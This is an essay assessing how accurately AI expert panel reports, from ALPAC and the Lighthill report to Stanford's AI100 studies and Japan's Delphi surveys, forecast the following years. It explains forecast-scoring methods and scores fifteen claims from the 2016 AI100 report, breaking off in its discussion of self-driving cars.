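# How well expert panel reports on AI have anticipated the following five years

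## What expert panel reports are and how their forecasts can be scored

An expert panel report is an assessment that a selected group of specialists agrees on and publishes jointly. Universities, governments and international bodies commission such reports on artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known series is the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford University hosts. Its panels published reports in September 2016, September 2021 and November 2026.

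These reports mostly describe the present, but each panel also wrote about the years ahead. After five years, its expectations can be compared with what happened. The people behind the 2026 report have begun to do this. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the notice of a talk by the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, announces a return to the 2021 panel's predictions to examine why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling would go. Scaling means improving AI systems by training them with more computing power and data.

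Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reproduces the 2026 panel's 12 takeaways, one of which is that few people predicted where AI would be today. If that is right, a panel that failed to predict it did no worse than most people. But if surveys, markets or individual forecasters came closer over the same years, we would need to explain what about the way panels work made their forecasts less accurate.

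### How an AI100 report comes about

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, proposed the One Hundred Year Study. As president of AAAI, a scientific society for AI, he had earlier commissioned a one-year study of the field's long-term future. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) explained that many of that study's questions were too hard to address in a single setting, and that a university would be the most stable host for a longer one. Stanford accepted the proposal in June 2014. According to *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), the endowment lasts "for as long as Stanford exists". Forecast accuracy was on the agenda from the beginning, as the 2014 memo lists the question of how well people had predicted past advances in AI under technical trends and surprises.

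A standing committee with rotating membership oversees the study but does not write the reports. It began with seven members, led by the computer scientist Barbara Grosz. Every five years the committee recruits a study panel, which AI100 describes as researchers who build AI systems or study their effects on society. The committee also writes the panel's charge, which strongly influences what the panel can get right or wrong. For the 2016 report, the committee asked for a view of the next 15 years in a typical North American city. For 2021, it widened the scope to the whole world and introduced twelve questions, such as what the most important advances in AI are and what the prospects are for more general AI. Later panels answer the same questions so that readers can compare their answers.

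The 2016 and 2021 panels had 17 members each. The 2026 panel had 12 (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The panels mix academics with people from company laboratories. Most members come from computer science, with a minority from law, economics, political science and sociology. The roboticist Julie Shah sat on the first two panels and the AI researcher Toby Walsh on the last two, so a panel that reviews the previous panel's work is partly assessing its own members.

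Horvitz's plan gave a panel about a year. AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* roughly kept to that schedule. The standing committee defined the charge in the summer of 2019, the panel started work in mid-autumn 2020, and the report was published in September 2021. The first panel was more rushed because AI was entering daily life faster than the committee had expected, and its members drafted several sections in one day at a conference in February 2016. On either schedule, the text is some months old when it appears, and the 2026 panel warned readers that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it."

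The requirement that members agree on the wording matters most for forecasting. In its acknowledgements, the 2021 panel thanked the standing committee for comments on everything down to individual word choices, and singled out the committee's chair, Peter Stone, for negotiating solutions to the "not-uncommon differences of opinion" in a group that the committee had deliberately made diverse. The 2016 panel, which Stone had chaired, deliberately gave little weight to positions it thought too optimistic or too pessimistic. This is a sensible way to produce a sober document, but it gave a member who privately put the chance of something dramatic at one in four no obvious place to report that estimate.

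The United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2025. The panel's mandate, according to its *Preliminary Report* (2026), is to document disagreements among scientists as well as consensus.

### How panels differ from other forecasters

Expert panel reports are one of several sources of predictions about AI. These sources differ in whose views they present, how they combine those views, and whether they state probabilities.

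| Source | Who speaks | How views combine | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel report | A selected group, under one name | Discussion and negotiated wording | Rarely |
| Survey of researchers | Each respondent, usually without a name | Arithmetic, usually the median | Often |
| Forecasting tournament | Each participant, who later gets a score | Arithmetic, sometimes after discussion | Always |
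| Prediction market | Traders with something at stake | The market price | Always, since the price serves as one |
| Individual forecaster | One named person | No pooling | Sometimes |

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities on fixed questions, and the organisers later score those probabilities. Some methods do not fit a single category. In a Delphi survey, for instance, experts answer in several rounds and see the group's earlier answers before answering again, so they influence one another but do not write a common text.

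When a panel agrees on a written summary, it can lose a minority view that would be visible in the experts' individual forecasts. Suppose that 14 of 17 experts put the chance of some breakthrough within five years at 5%, and the other three put it at 60%. The median is 5%, the average is about 15%, and the raw answers show that three people disagreed sharply. A panel of the same 17 will probably write that the breakthrough is unlikely in the near future, which is fair to the majority but leaves no record of the dissent.

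Small teams can also be more definite than committees. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual survey of the field whose writers make predictions each year and return to grade them. The past calls that Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, picked out include the failure of the chipmaker Nvidia to acquire the chip designer Arm, which anyone can check with a yes or a no. (All the calls in that announcement are hits, which is a reason to prefer a full list to a selection.)

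### From sentences to scorable claims

A scorable claim is a statement about the future definite enough that a later reader can say whether it came true. Panels often describe the present in a way that sounds like a prediction, so identifying scorable claims takes some care. For example, the 2021 panel noted that some of the field's challenge problems, like making independent mathematical discoveries, had "remained open". This described the field in 2021, so later AI results in mathematics do not make it false, though a reader could easily have wrongly inferred that the problems would stay open.

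The next step is to separate dated claims from undated ones. Horvitz's 2016 slides summarise both types from the first report, including a dated claim that cities and federal agencies would rely heavily on AI in law enforcement by 2030 and an undated claim that autonomous transportation would "soon be commonplace". Throwing out every undated claim would leave very little to score and would favour the vaguest writers. Graders can instead read "soon", "near future" and "coming years" as meaning before the next report in the series, about five years, and note that they set the deadline themselves.

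Each claim then gets one of five labels. A hypothetical example shows how they differ. A panel writes about a household robot in 2016, and the robot first reaches ordinary shops in 2021.

| Label | When it applies | What the 2016 panel might have written |
|---|---|---|
| Borne out | The development came roughly as and when stated | Shops will sell such robots by about 2021 |
| Too optimistic on timing | The panel expected it sooner than it came | Shops will sell such robots by 2018 |
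| Too slow | The panel expected it later than it came, or called it remote when it was near | Such robots are decades away |
| Wrong | The claim failed in substance, whatever the date | Only factories will ever buy such robots |
| Unscorable | No outcome could settle the claim | Such robots could change family life |

Forecasts most often get the last label because they use the word "could". The 2016 panel wrote that AI applications could improve the health of millions of people in the coming years, but only if they gained the trust of doctors, nurses and patients. Better health would confirm this forecast, but a lack of improvement wouldn't refute it, because it could be blamed on a lack of trust.

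Claims with distant deadlines can bias an early count. Much of the 2016 report looks to 2030, which has not arrived. A scorer can label a development that has already happened, but one that hasn't may still happen by the deadline. An early count will therefore find cases where a panel expected progress to be too slow before it finds cases where a panel was too optimistic. The fair approach is to leave claims about developments that haven't happened unscored until their deadline, and to report how many there are.

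The labels also don't reflect how difficult each prediction was. "No major change in X" is usually true over five years, so a panel can get many claims right by predicting that things will stay the same. The raw percentage of correct claims therefore means little and is a poor basis for ranking reports. It is more useful to ask which claims an informed reader at the time would have disputed.

Forecasts about capability should be scored separately from forecasts about deployment or social impact. Capability is what a system can do, at least in a laboratory or on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). Deployment and social impact concern what people do with the system, which also depends on prices, laws, habits and trust. In 2021, for example, the panel observed in a single sentence that the predicted rapid progress in fully autonomous driving had failed to materialise and that such vehicles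 had begun operating in selected places. A forecast that "a car can drive itself through a city" therefore deserves a different mark from a forecast that "most people will ride in one". Horvitz had already listed delays in putting AI advances to use as a separate topic in 2014, with healthcare as the main example. A panel could easily be too cautious about capability and too optimistic about deployment in the same chapter, and the two errors would cancel out in a single overall grade.

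### What a panel left out

Some of the worst forecasting failures are omissions, which can't be found by scoring a report's claims. An omission is a major development of the following five years that the report did not raise as a possibility. Every claim in a report could prove correct and its readers could still be unprepared if it left out the most important development. For a government official who used the report to plan, an omission would probably be more harmful than an incorrect claim.

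Omissions are also easy to overcount. Any report leaves out an unlimited number of possible events, but a later grader thinks only of the few that occurred, and hindsight makes these look more obvious than they were. In *"I Knew It Would Happen"*, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975) asked people to give probabilities for possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their own numbers. For events they believed had happened, people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had. If people misremember their own forecasts this way, a grader's sense of what a committee "should have seen" is even less reliable.

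When a panel report omits a development, it helps to check whether somebody had raised the possibility in print before the panel finished. Horvitz, who founded AI100, listed topics he thought worth studying in its 2014 founding memo, including software that persuades voters by stealth, criminal uses of AI and loss of control over AI systems. If the specialist literature also missed a development, it was probably hard to foresee, so the omission reflects less on the panel than leaving out something already in the memo.

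Scoring should also take account of a report's scope. Military applications were outside the 2016 report's remit, so their absence doesn't show that the panel lacked foresight, though one may still fault the people who set the remit. A panel should get only modest credit for merely mentioning something that later happens. A list of fifty possibilities will include most of what happens and much that doesn't, and readers won't know which items to prepare for.

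### Scoring probabilities

Where forecasters give numbers, there is a better tool. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for both outcomes and so gives values twice as large for yes-or-no questions.)

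If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, one who gave it 50% scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, and one who gave it 90% scores 0.01. If the event does not happen, the same three forecasts score 0.04, 0.25 and 0.81. A forecaster who always says 50% always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for someone who claims to know nothing.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster thinks the chance of an event is q and states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of this expression with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest when p equals q. For example, a forecaster who thinks the chance is 70% has an expected score of 0.21 when stating 70%, 0.30 when stating 100%, and 0.25 when stating 50%.

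Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. About 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. A well-calibrated forecaster can still have a worse Brier score than a less calibrated one. If seven of ten questions turn out yes, someone who said 70% to all ten is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who gave 90% to those seven and 20% to the other three is slightly less well calibrated but scores a better 0.019, because they distinguished the likely events from the unlikely ones.

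Forecasts worded like "likely in the coming years" can't be scored this way. The 2021 panel wrote that AI systems "will likely remain very far from human abilities" unless developers tied them more closely to the physical world. If "likely" means 60%, the score is 0.16 if the claim comes true and 0.36 if it doesn't. At 90%, the scores are 0.01 and 0.81. The panel can therefore look cautious or reckless depending on which number the grader chooses. The outcome is just as hard to determine, because the sentence gives no date and no measure of "very far".

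The evidence suggests that readers don't agree even roughly on what such words mean. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes a 1951 American intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ran from about 20% to about 80%. This is a concern for anyone who relies on panel reports, because it shows that even the people who write a report can agree on its wording without agreeing on the forecast.

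Defining words such as "very likely" helps less than one would expect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which produces the best-known panel reports on any subject, publishes a key in which "very likely" means a chance above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from those reports and asked what probabilities they took them to mean. Many answers fell outside the official ranges even when the volunteers had the key in front of them, and the answers tended to be closer to 50% than the scientists intended. The obvious remedy is to print the number next to the word, but the committee writing the report would then have to agree on a number.

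### Earlier attempts to grade technology forecasts

Earlier studies of old technology forecasts give some idea of what to expect. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had judges assess the list. They found fewer than half of the forecasts both good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications.

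Later studies used wider samples. Carie Mullins (2012), in *Retrospective Analysis of Technology Forecasting*, and Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, collected forecasts from published documents, recorded features such as method and time horizon, and checked whether and when each predicted event happened. Of the nine features that Fye and colleagues tested, only method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts were more accurate when they had shorter horizons or used quantitative methods such as extending a trend. Expert forecasts had the largest share of events that eventually happened, but quantitative forecasts were more accurate about the date. Timing errors were split about equally between too early and too late. If AI panels follow the same pattern, they should name the right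 developments but misjudge the years, without consistently predicting them too early or too late. A consistent error in one direction would suggest something specific to AI or to panels.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) asked expert assessors to rate forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They judged the overall accuracy to be quite high, and considerably higher for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects. That agrees with Albright, and Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than the rest. This record suggests that AI should be one of the easier subjects to forecast. I would not give this too much weight, since much of the earlier success may be due to steady improvement in hardware, which forecasters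 could predict by extending the trend.

Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was much less encouraged by the past forecasting exercises he reviewed in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019). These exercises looked ten years or more ahead, and he concluded that little could be learned from them. The forecasts were often too imprecise to judge, the forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, and in most cases there was no simple baseline for comparison, so nobody could tell whether the questions had been hard. AI100 reports share the first two faults. The lack of a baseline is easier to fix, because other people were making forecasts about AI over the same years, many of them numerical.

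## Panels before 2016

Governments and scientific societies asked experts to judge the prospects of AI decades before Stanford's first report, and some of those judgements can now be checked against at least thirty years of history. The best documented come from an American committee, a British mathematician, a scientific society's study group and a repeated Japanese poll of thousands of specialists.

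### ALPAC and machine translation

In April 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its role was to advise the National Science Foundation, the CIA and the Defense Department, which had spent about a decade funding research on machine translation, mostly from Russian. Hutchins (1996) noted in the retrospective *ALPAC* that two of the members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. No member was still active in the field, although the committee heard from people who were.

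ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as a computer turning source text into useful target text with no human translating or editing. It said that nobody had yet translated general scientific text this way and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of anyone doing so. The report called a sudden success possible but very unlikely.

The 1966 ALPAC report drew on good evidence about the machine translation systems of its day. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing the output by hand removed most of the savings. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for translations from outside contractors.

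The forecast proved correct over the next five years, though there is some doubt about the word "useful". Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, wrote that scientists at two nuclear research centres, Oak Ridge and Euratom, had chosen machine translations when they could have had human ones. They were probably willing to put up with rough English to get a text quickly.

Over thirty years, the developments traced in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (Hutchins, 2014) proved the judgement wrong. The US Air Force installed a system called Systran in 1970, and the European Commission followed in 1976. At the end of the 1980s, a group at IBM published results from a system that used only statistics from large collections of text, without grammar rules. By the late 1990s, anyone with an internet connection could use Babelfish, an online translation service, and machine translation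 had become a mass-market product.

The committee judged demand less well. It found no shortage of translators, since one government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. But it considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies, who mainly wanted Russian translated into English. From the mid-1970s the demand came from multilingual administrations and international trade in Europe, Canada and Japan. As Hutchins explains, the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers, because each reader of raw machine output lost time. By the same calculation, machine translation is cheaper when a text has only one reader, as it usually does on a free translation website.

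Hutchins also credits the committee's report with ending substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, and with persuading other scientists that the, subject was so hopeless that researchers kept quiet about their interest in it. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, found only a small number of American projects left and thought the committee might give the subject "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Some of the decline had other causes. The project at Georgetown University, whose results ALPAC criticised, had received no money since 1963, and Harvard's had ended in 1964. Troike thought the committee's conclusion was not strictly justified but called the cut timely, on the grounds that the existing programmes had largely exhausted what was possible at the time.

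ALPAC wanted some funding to continue. The Academy feared that readers of the report would also cut basic research on language and computers, so it asked Pierce for a separate statement. Pierce recommended $2.5 to $3 million a year for that research. He warned that small-scale experiments had "proved seriously deceptive" and that researchers would meet the real problems only when they worked with large grammars, dictionaries and bodies of text. This was good advice because the statistical methods that later succeeded depended on very large bodies of text, although the committee did not foresee those methods.

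### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council, Britain's main funder of university science, wanted help deciding which AI projects to support. Its head, Brian Flowers, turned to Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for work on fluid dynamics. In his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described his assessment as the view of "a lay person after two months spent looking through the literature" and talking to researchers.

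Lighthill sorted the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain, and a middle category of robot-building that was supposed to connect the two. He approved of automation and brain studies in principle but thought the middle category had achieved little. He saw the combinatorial explosion as the main technical obstacle. The number of possibilities a program has to examine multiplies with every step, so methods that worked on toy problems tended to fail on real ones. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves in each position, looking four moves ahead means checking about 810,000 sequences, and looking six ahead means checking about 729 million.

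Lighthill was also sceptical of some correspondents' forecasts that machines might reach an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000. He advised readers to compare such predictions with how earlier ones had turned out. He was right to doubt those dates, which were much too optimistic. His remarks on chess held up less well. He found the best programs no better than a good club amateur, and in 1978 the Scottish master David Levy won a ten-year-old bet that no computer would beat him in a match. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

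The council printed the survey with four commentaries in the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973). One was by Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh. His group had built Freddy, a robot that could pick parts out of a heap and assemble a toy car, so Lighthill's criticism of robot-building applied directly to his laboratory. Michie defended the work in print and in a televised BBC debate, where John McCarthy of Stanford, a founder of AI, joined him.

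In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy complained that Lighthill cited many authors but no specific papers. His more serious objection was that Lighthill's three categories left out what McCarthy considered the field's main scientific work, the study of information and problem-solving regardless of whether a brain or a machine does the solving. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, but conceded that their research had serious deficiencies.

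The Lighthill report is a borderline case because one outsider wrote it, and the specialists who disagreed responded under their own names in the same volume. It is therefore closer to an individual's forecast than to a panel's, and its readers could see a dispute that a committee would have negotiated out of the text. It is included here because a public body commissioned it to guide funding and it was treated as an official assessment. British support for AI shrank to a few universities and recovered only with a government computing programme in 1983, though historians still argue over how much of the decline was due to the report.

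### The AAAI study at Asilomar

The AAAI study that Horvitz later described as the root of AI100 began in 2008. He led it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Barbara Grosz, who later led AI100's standing committee, and Peter Stone, who led its first panel. The participants talked by email and telephone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

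One subgroup considered the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which computers begin designing computers more intelligent than themselves. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about this and about any large-scale loss of control over AI systems. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. Some panellists wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion and work out how likely it was. Horvitz and Selman did not say how many panellists wanted this research, and they did not attach a number or date to "low likelihood". No intelligence explosion had happened by 2014, as almost any sceptic would have predicted.

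The panel was more definite about the pace of progress. Its chairs wrote that AI scientists openly called progress "somewhat disappointing", though they did see steady advances and faster adoption. Three years later, the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs assign photographs to 1,000 categories, produced a result that few in the field had expected. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a program that used deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

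In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had felt no great urgency. He reported that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because machines were at last starting to see and hear. He noted that the core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He wrote that the advance "was not anticipated/predicted" and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks.

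The interim report omits deep learning, although one of the panellists, Andrew Ng, was already working on it. In June 2009, two months before the report appeared, Ng and two Stanford colleagues published a paper on training large neural networks with graphics processors, the kind of chip that Krizhevsky and his co-authors later used. However, the panel's task was to consider how AI would affect society, and nobody had asked it for a technical forecast.

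The panel did better on its near-term topics. The panellists asked who would be liable when an autonomous system caused harm, what would happen when machines appeared to care about their users, and how criminals or hostile governments might use AI to build more capable malware. Horvitz and Selman wrote that they knew of no such use so far but recommended preparing for it. Most of this was advice, which no outcome can prove wrong, but it would have directed officials who followed it to useful topics.

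### Japan's Delphi surveys

Japan has surveyed experts about the next thirty years of science and technology roughly every five years since 1971. Yokoo (2011) described the procedure in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* for the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, which has run the surveys since the fifth one. Experts are given a list of possible developments, called topics, and estimate how important each is and when it will arrive. Each survey has two rounds, and the median year becomes the forecast. The 1971 survey had 644 topics and 2,482 responses, and by 1992 the number of topics had grown to 1,149.

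The second round makes a modest difference. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that the tenth survey's second round moved the expected date two or three years later for about 20% of topics and narrowed the spread of answers for about half of them.

The institute also checks its old surveys, which few forecasting bodies do. Groups of experts mark each topic as fully, partly or not realised. In about 2009, as part of the ninth survey, they reviewed the first five and judged around 70% of the topics fully or partly realised. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), gives the following shares for each survey roughly twenty years after it was made.

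| Survey | Year of check | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fifth survey's score depends on how partly realised topics are counted. It is 68% if they earn full credit, 39% if they earn half and 10% if they earn none. The topics became harder over time, so the decline in full realisation doesn't necessarily mean that the experts became worse at forecasting. Topics that the experts expected to be realised soon made up 24% of the first survey and under 2% of the fifth. Later surveys also contained more topics about how widely people would use a technology, and these tend to be only partly realised. 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023) checked 1,596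 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys and again found that about 70% were fully or partly realised.

The assessors could be generous. In 1992 the experts expected researchers to develop AI that mimics the brain's thought process by 2017. The assessors marked this partly realised in 2009, when AI researchers were describing their own progress as disappointing. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the same survey that were realised more than five years ahead of schedule, all of them only partly.

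The published rates do not measure timing either. The assessors often could not identify the year something had happened, so they did not compare forecast dates with actual ones. A topic realised fifteen years late counts the same as one realised on time. Some forecast dates were pushed back in later surveys. In 1977 the experts expected a way to prevent cancer from spreading within the body by 1993, but the survey of about 2009 gave a date of 2023.

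Information and communication technology was one of the stronger fields, with a high share of fully realised topics, according to Yokoo. Environment, health care and life science scored well on the looser measure that includes partial success, while transport and energy did poorly on both. In 1971 the experts foresaw a worldwide computer network for travel and hotel reservations, although they expected it by 1980. When forecasts in this field failed, it was often because a different technology did the job instead. In 1992, for example, the experts expected a digital telephone network called ISDN to link almost every country by 2004, but other technology overtook it.

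Yokoo points out that a median can hide the few respondents who foresee a breakthrough. Shortly before scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in February 1997, the experts had forecast that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015.

The topic lists can omit whole subjects, as happened with AI. 岸本 and 富澤 (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, counted the topics in each survey that mention AI by name. They found 14 in 1992, one in 2005, none in 2010, 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. The organisers choose topics some years before they publish, so they left AI out of the 2010 survey at about the time of the Asilomar meeting. The realisation rate covers only listed topics, so it doesn't reflect this omission.

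### Scepticism over five years and over thirty

ALPAC and Lighthill were both largely right about the following five years, although anyone who took their scepticism as a lasting verdict was wrong within about thirty years. Both had examined the methods of their day carefully and found real weaknesses, but the methods changed. The Asilomar panel's view of the field's pace was out of date within three years. In both translation and image recognition, the new methods relied on far more data than the old ones. None of these reports gave a date after which readers should stop relying on it, and the public came to take ALPAC's "no immediate or predictable prospect" to mean no prospect at all.

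A sceptical report can also help its own forecast come true by leading funders to withdraw, which slows progress. This effect was probably small in the first five years after the ALPAC report, because researchers in Canada, France and Germany carried on and did not produce useful unedited translations of general scientific text by 1971 either. But American researchers spent much of the next two decades without substantial government support, and nobody can say how much sooner statistical methods might have arrived if they had kept it.

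## The 2016 AI100 report, scored

The first panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) had to consider how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), covers eight domains: transportation, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment, and entertainment. In each, the panel looked back to 2000 and ahead fifteen years. The standing committee wrote in the preface that it hoped the report would prove useful "for both its failures and successes" in predicting where AI would go.

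The table below scores fifteen of the panel's claims. Claims that are undated or say "soon" or "near future" have a deadline of 2021, and they keep their 2021 label in 2026. "Open" means that the development has not happened yet and its deadline has not passed.

| What the panel expected | When | Score in 2021 | Score at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide adoption of self-driving cars | 2020 | Too optimistic on timing | Too optimistic on timing |
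| Autonomous transportation is commonplace | "Soon" | Too optimistic on timing | Too optimistic on timing |
| Traffic jams and parking problems become obsolete | 2030 | Open | Open |
| Drones and robots deliver packages | 2030 | Open | Borne out, in limited areas |
| Cost and hardware keep home robots to narrow uses | "Foreseeable future" | Borne out | Borne out |
| Research on robot arms becomes applicable in the home | "Perhaps around 2025" | Open | Borne out, in demonstrations |
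| AI sorting and second checks speed up medical imaging | Next fifteen years | Open | Borne out |
| AI tutors spread in classrooms and homes | Next fifteen years | Open | Borne out |
| Cities rely heavily on AI for public safety, including predictive policing | 2030 | Open | Open |
| AI replaces tasks rather than jobs | "Near term" | Borne out | Borne out |
| Real-time translation between people | "Near horizon" | Borne out | Borne out |
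| People talk with robots and entertainment systems in increasingly human-like dialogue | Next fifteen years | Open | Borne out |
| AI techniques advance gradually, without sudden jumps | No date | Too slow | Too slow |
| Older forms of AI return as deep learning meets its limits | No date | Too optimistic on timing | Too optimistic on timing |
| No machines with long-term goals of their own, and no imminent threat | "Near future" | Borne out | Borne out |

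By the end of 2026, nine of the fifteen claims had come true, three had proved too optimistic, one had proved too pessimistic and two were still open. The record looks good partly because several of the nine were easy predictions. Few readers in 2016 would have disputed, for example, that AI tutors would become more common. A different choice of fifteen sentences would also change the totals. The panel did worst by expecting too much of self-driving cars and too little of language technology.

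### Self-driving cars

The panel had some reason for confidence about cars. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and no team finished. By 2016 Google's cars had logged more than 1.5 million miles. The panel remarked that few people had predicted that mainstream companies would be deploying autonomous cars by 2015, and it assumed that progress would continue at the same pace. It wrote that sensing software would soon outperform people at the skills needed for driving, and that better planning software would follow.

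The panel attributed the forecast of wide adoption by 2020 to "a recent report", and its footnote cites a Business Insider story about 10 million self-driving cars. But the panel expressed no doubt about the date and went on to discuss how adoption would spread to trucks and delivery vehicles. Such forecasts were common at the time. Stanford Magazine's *In Two Years, There Could Be 10 Million Self-Driving Cars* cites a 2017 prediction by the think tank RethinkX that the number of passenger vehicles on American roads would fall from 247 million in 2020 to 44 million in 2030. The panel bears more responsibility for its own claim, made twice, that autonomous transportation would soon be commonplace.

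In 2021, AI100's second panel annotated the first report page by page. It called the 2020 prediction "overly optimistic, in retrospect". The first panel had also suggested that self-driving cars might arrive suddenly enough to surprise the public. The second panel instead expected a gradual rollout, more like the switch to flat-screen televisions than to smartphones. It described a shuttle trial in one American city where human attendants often took over, especially for left turns in traffic, and where drizzle could stop the shuttle from sensing its surroundings. It also cited Rodney Brooks, a roboticist on the 2016 panel, who predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest cities before 2028.

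The rollout has indeed been gradual. Waymo, the Alphabet company that grew out of Google's project, reached 14 cities in September 2026, when it began admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Six weeks later, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could hail a ride. According to 商傳媒's *Waymo自動駕駛營收成長虧損擴大 Alphabet仍重金投資AI* (2026), Waymo operated in 15 American cities by the end of October, had tripled its annual rides to 15 million in 2025, and planned to expand to London and Tokyo. It also keeps enlarging its existing service areas, and expanded those in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within a single week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

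Waymo's fleet is still tiny compared with the number of cars on the road. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduced Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo cars around San Francisco, more than 900 around Los Angeles and more than 500 around Phoenix, but only dozens in Denver and San Antonio. The estimates add up to somewhat more than 3,600 cars, or about one for every 70,000 passenger vehicles in the United States.

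California's regulator publishes the most detailed figures. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported about 1.5 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. Waymo's remote staff still helped a car about four times per 100 rides, and the company did not use freeways for more than two months that summer. The business also depends on investors. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter.

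In 2026, driverless taxis are arguably commonplace in San Francisco, but not in a typical North American city. The panel's prediction that autonomous transportation would "soon" be commonplace was therefore wrong after five years and still wrong after ten. The panel also made the broader prediction that AI would probably transform urban transportation by 2030, which is still four years away.

The panel also contradicted itself about traffic. It wrote in its overview that self-driving vehicles would make traffic jams and parking problems obsolete, but in the transportation chapter it said that their effect on total car use was hard to predict because empty vehicles might add to the miles driven. The evidence so far supports the chapter. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet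 may have grown faster than demand or that Waymo may have been preparing cars for new territory, so the share could fall again.

### Delivery robots and home robots

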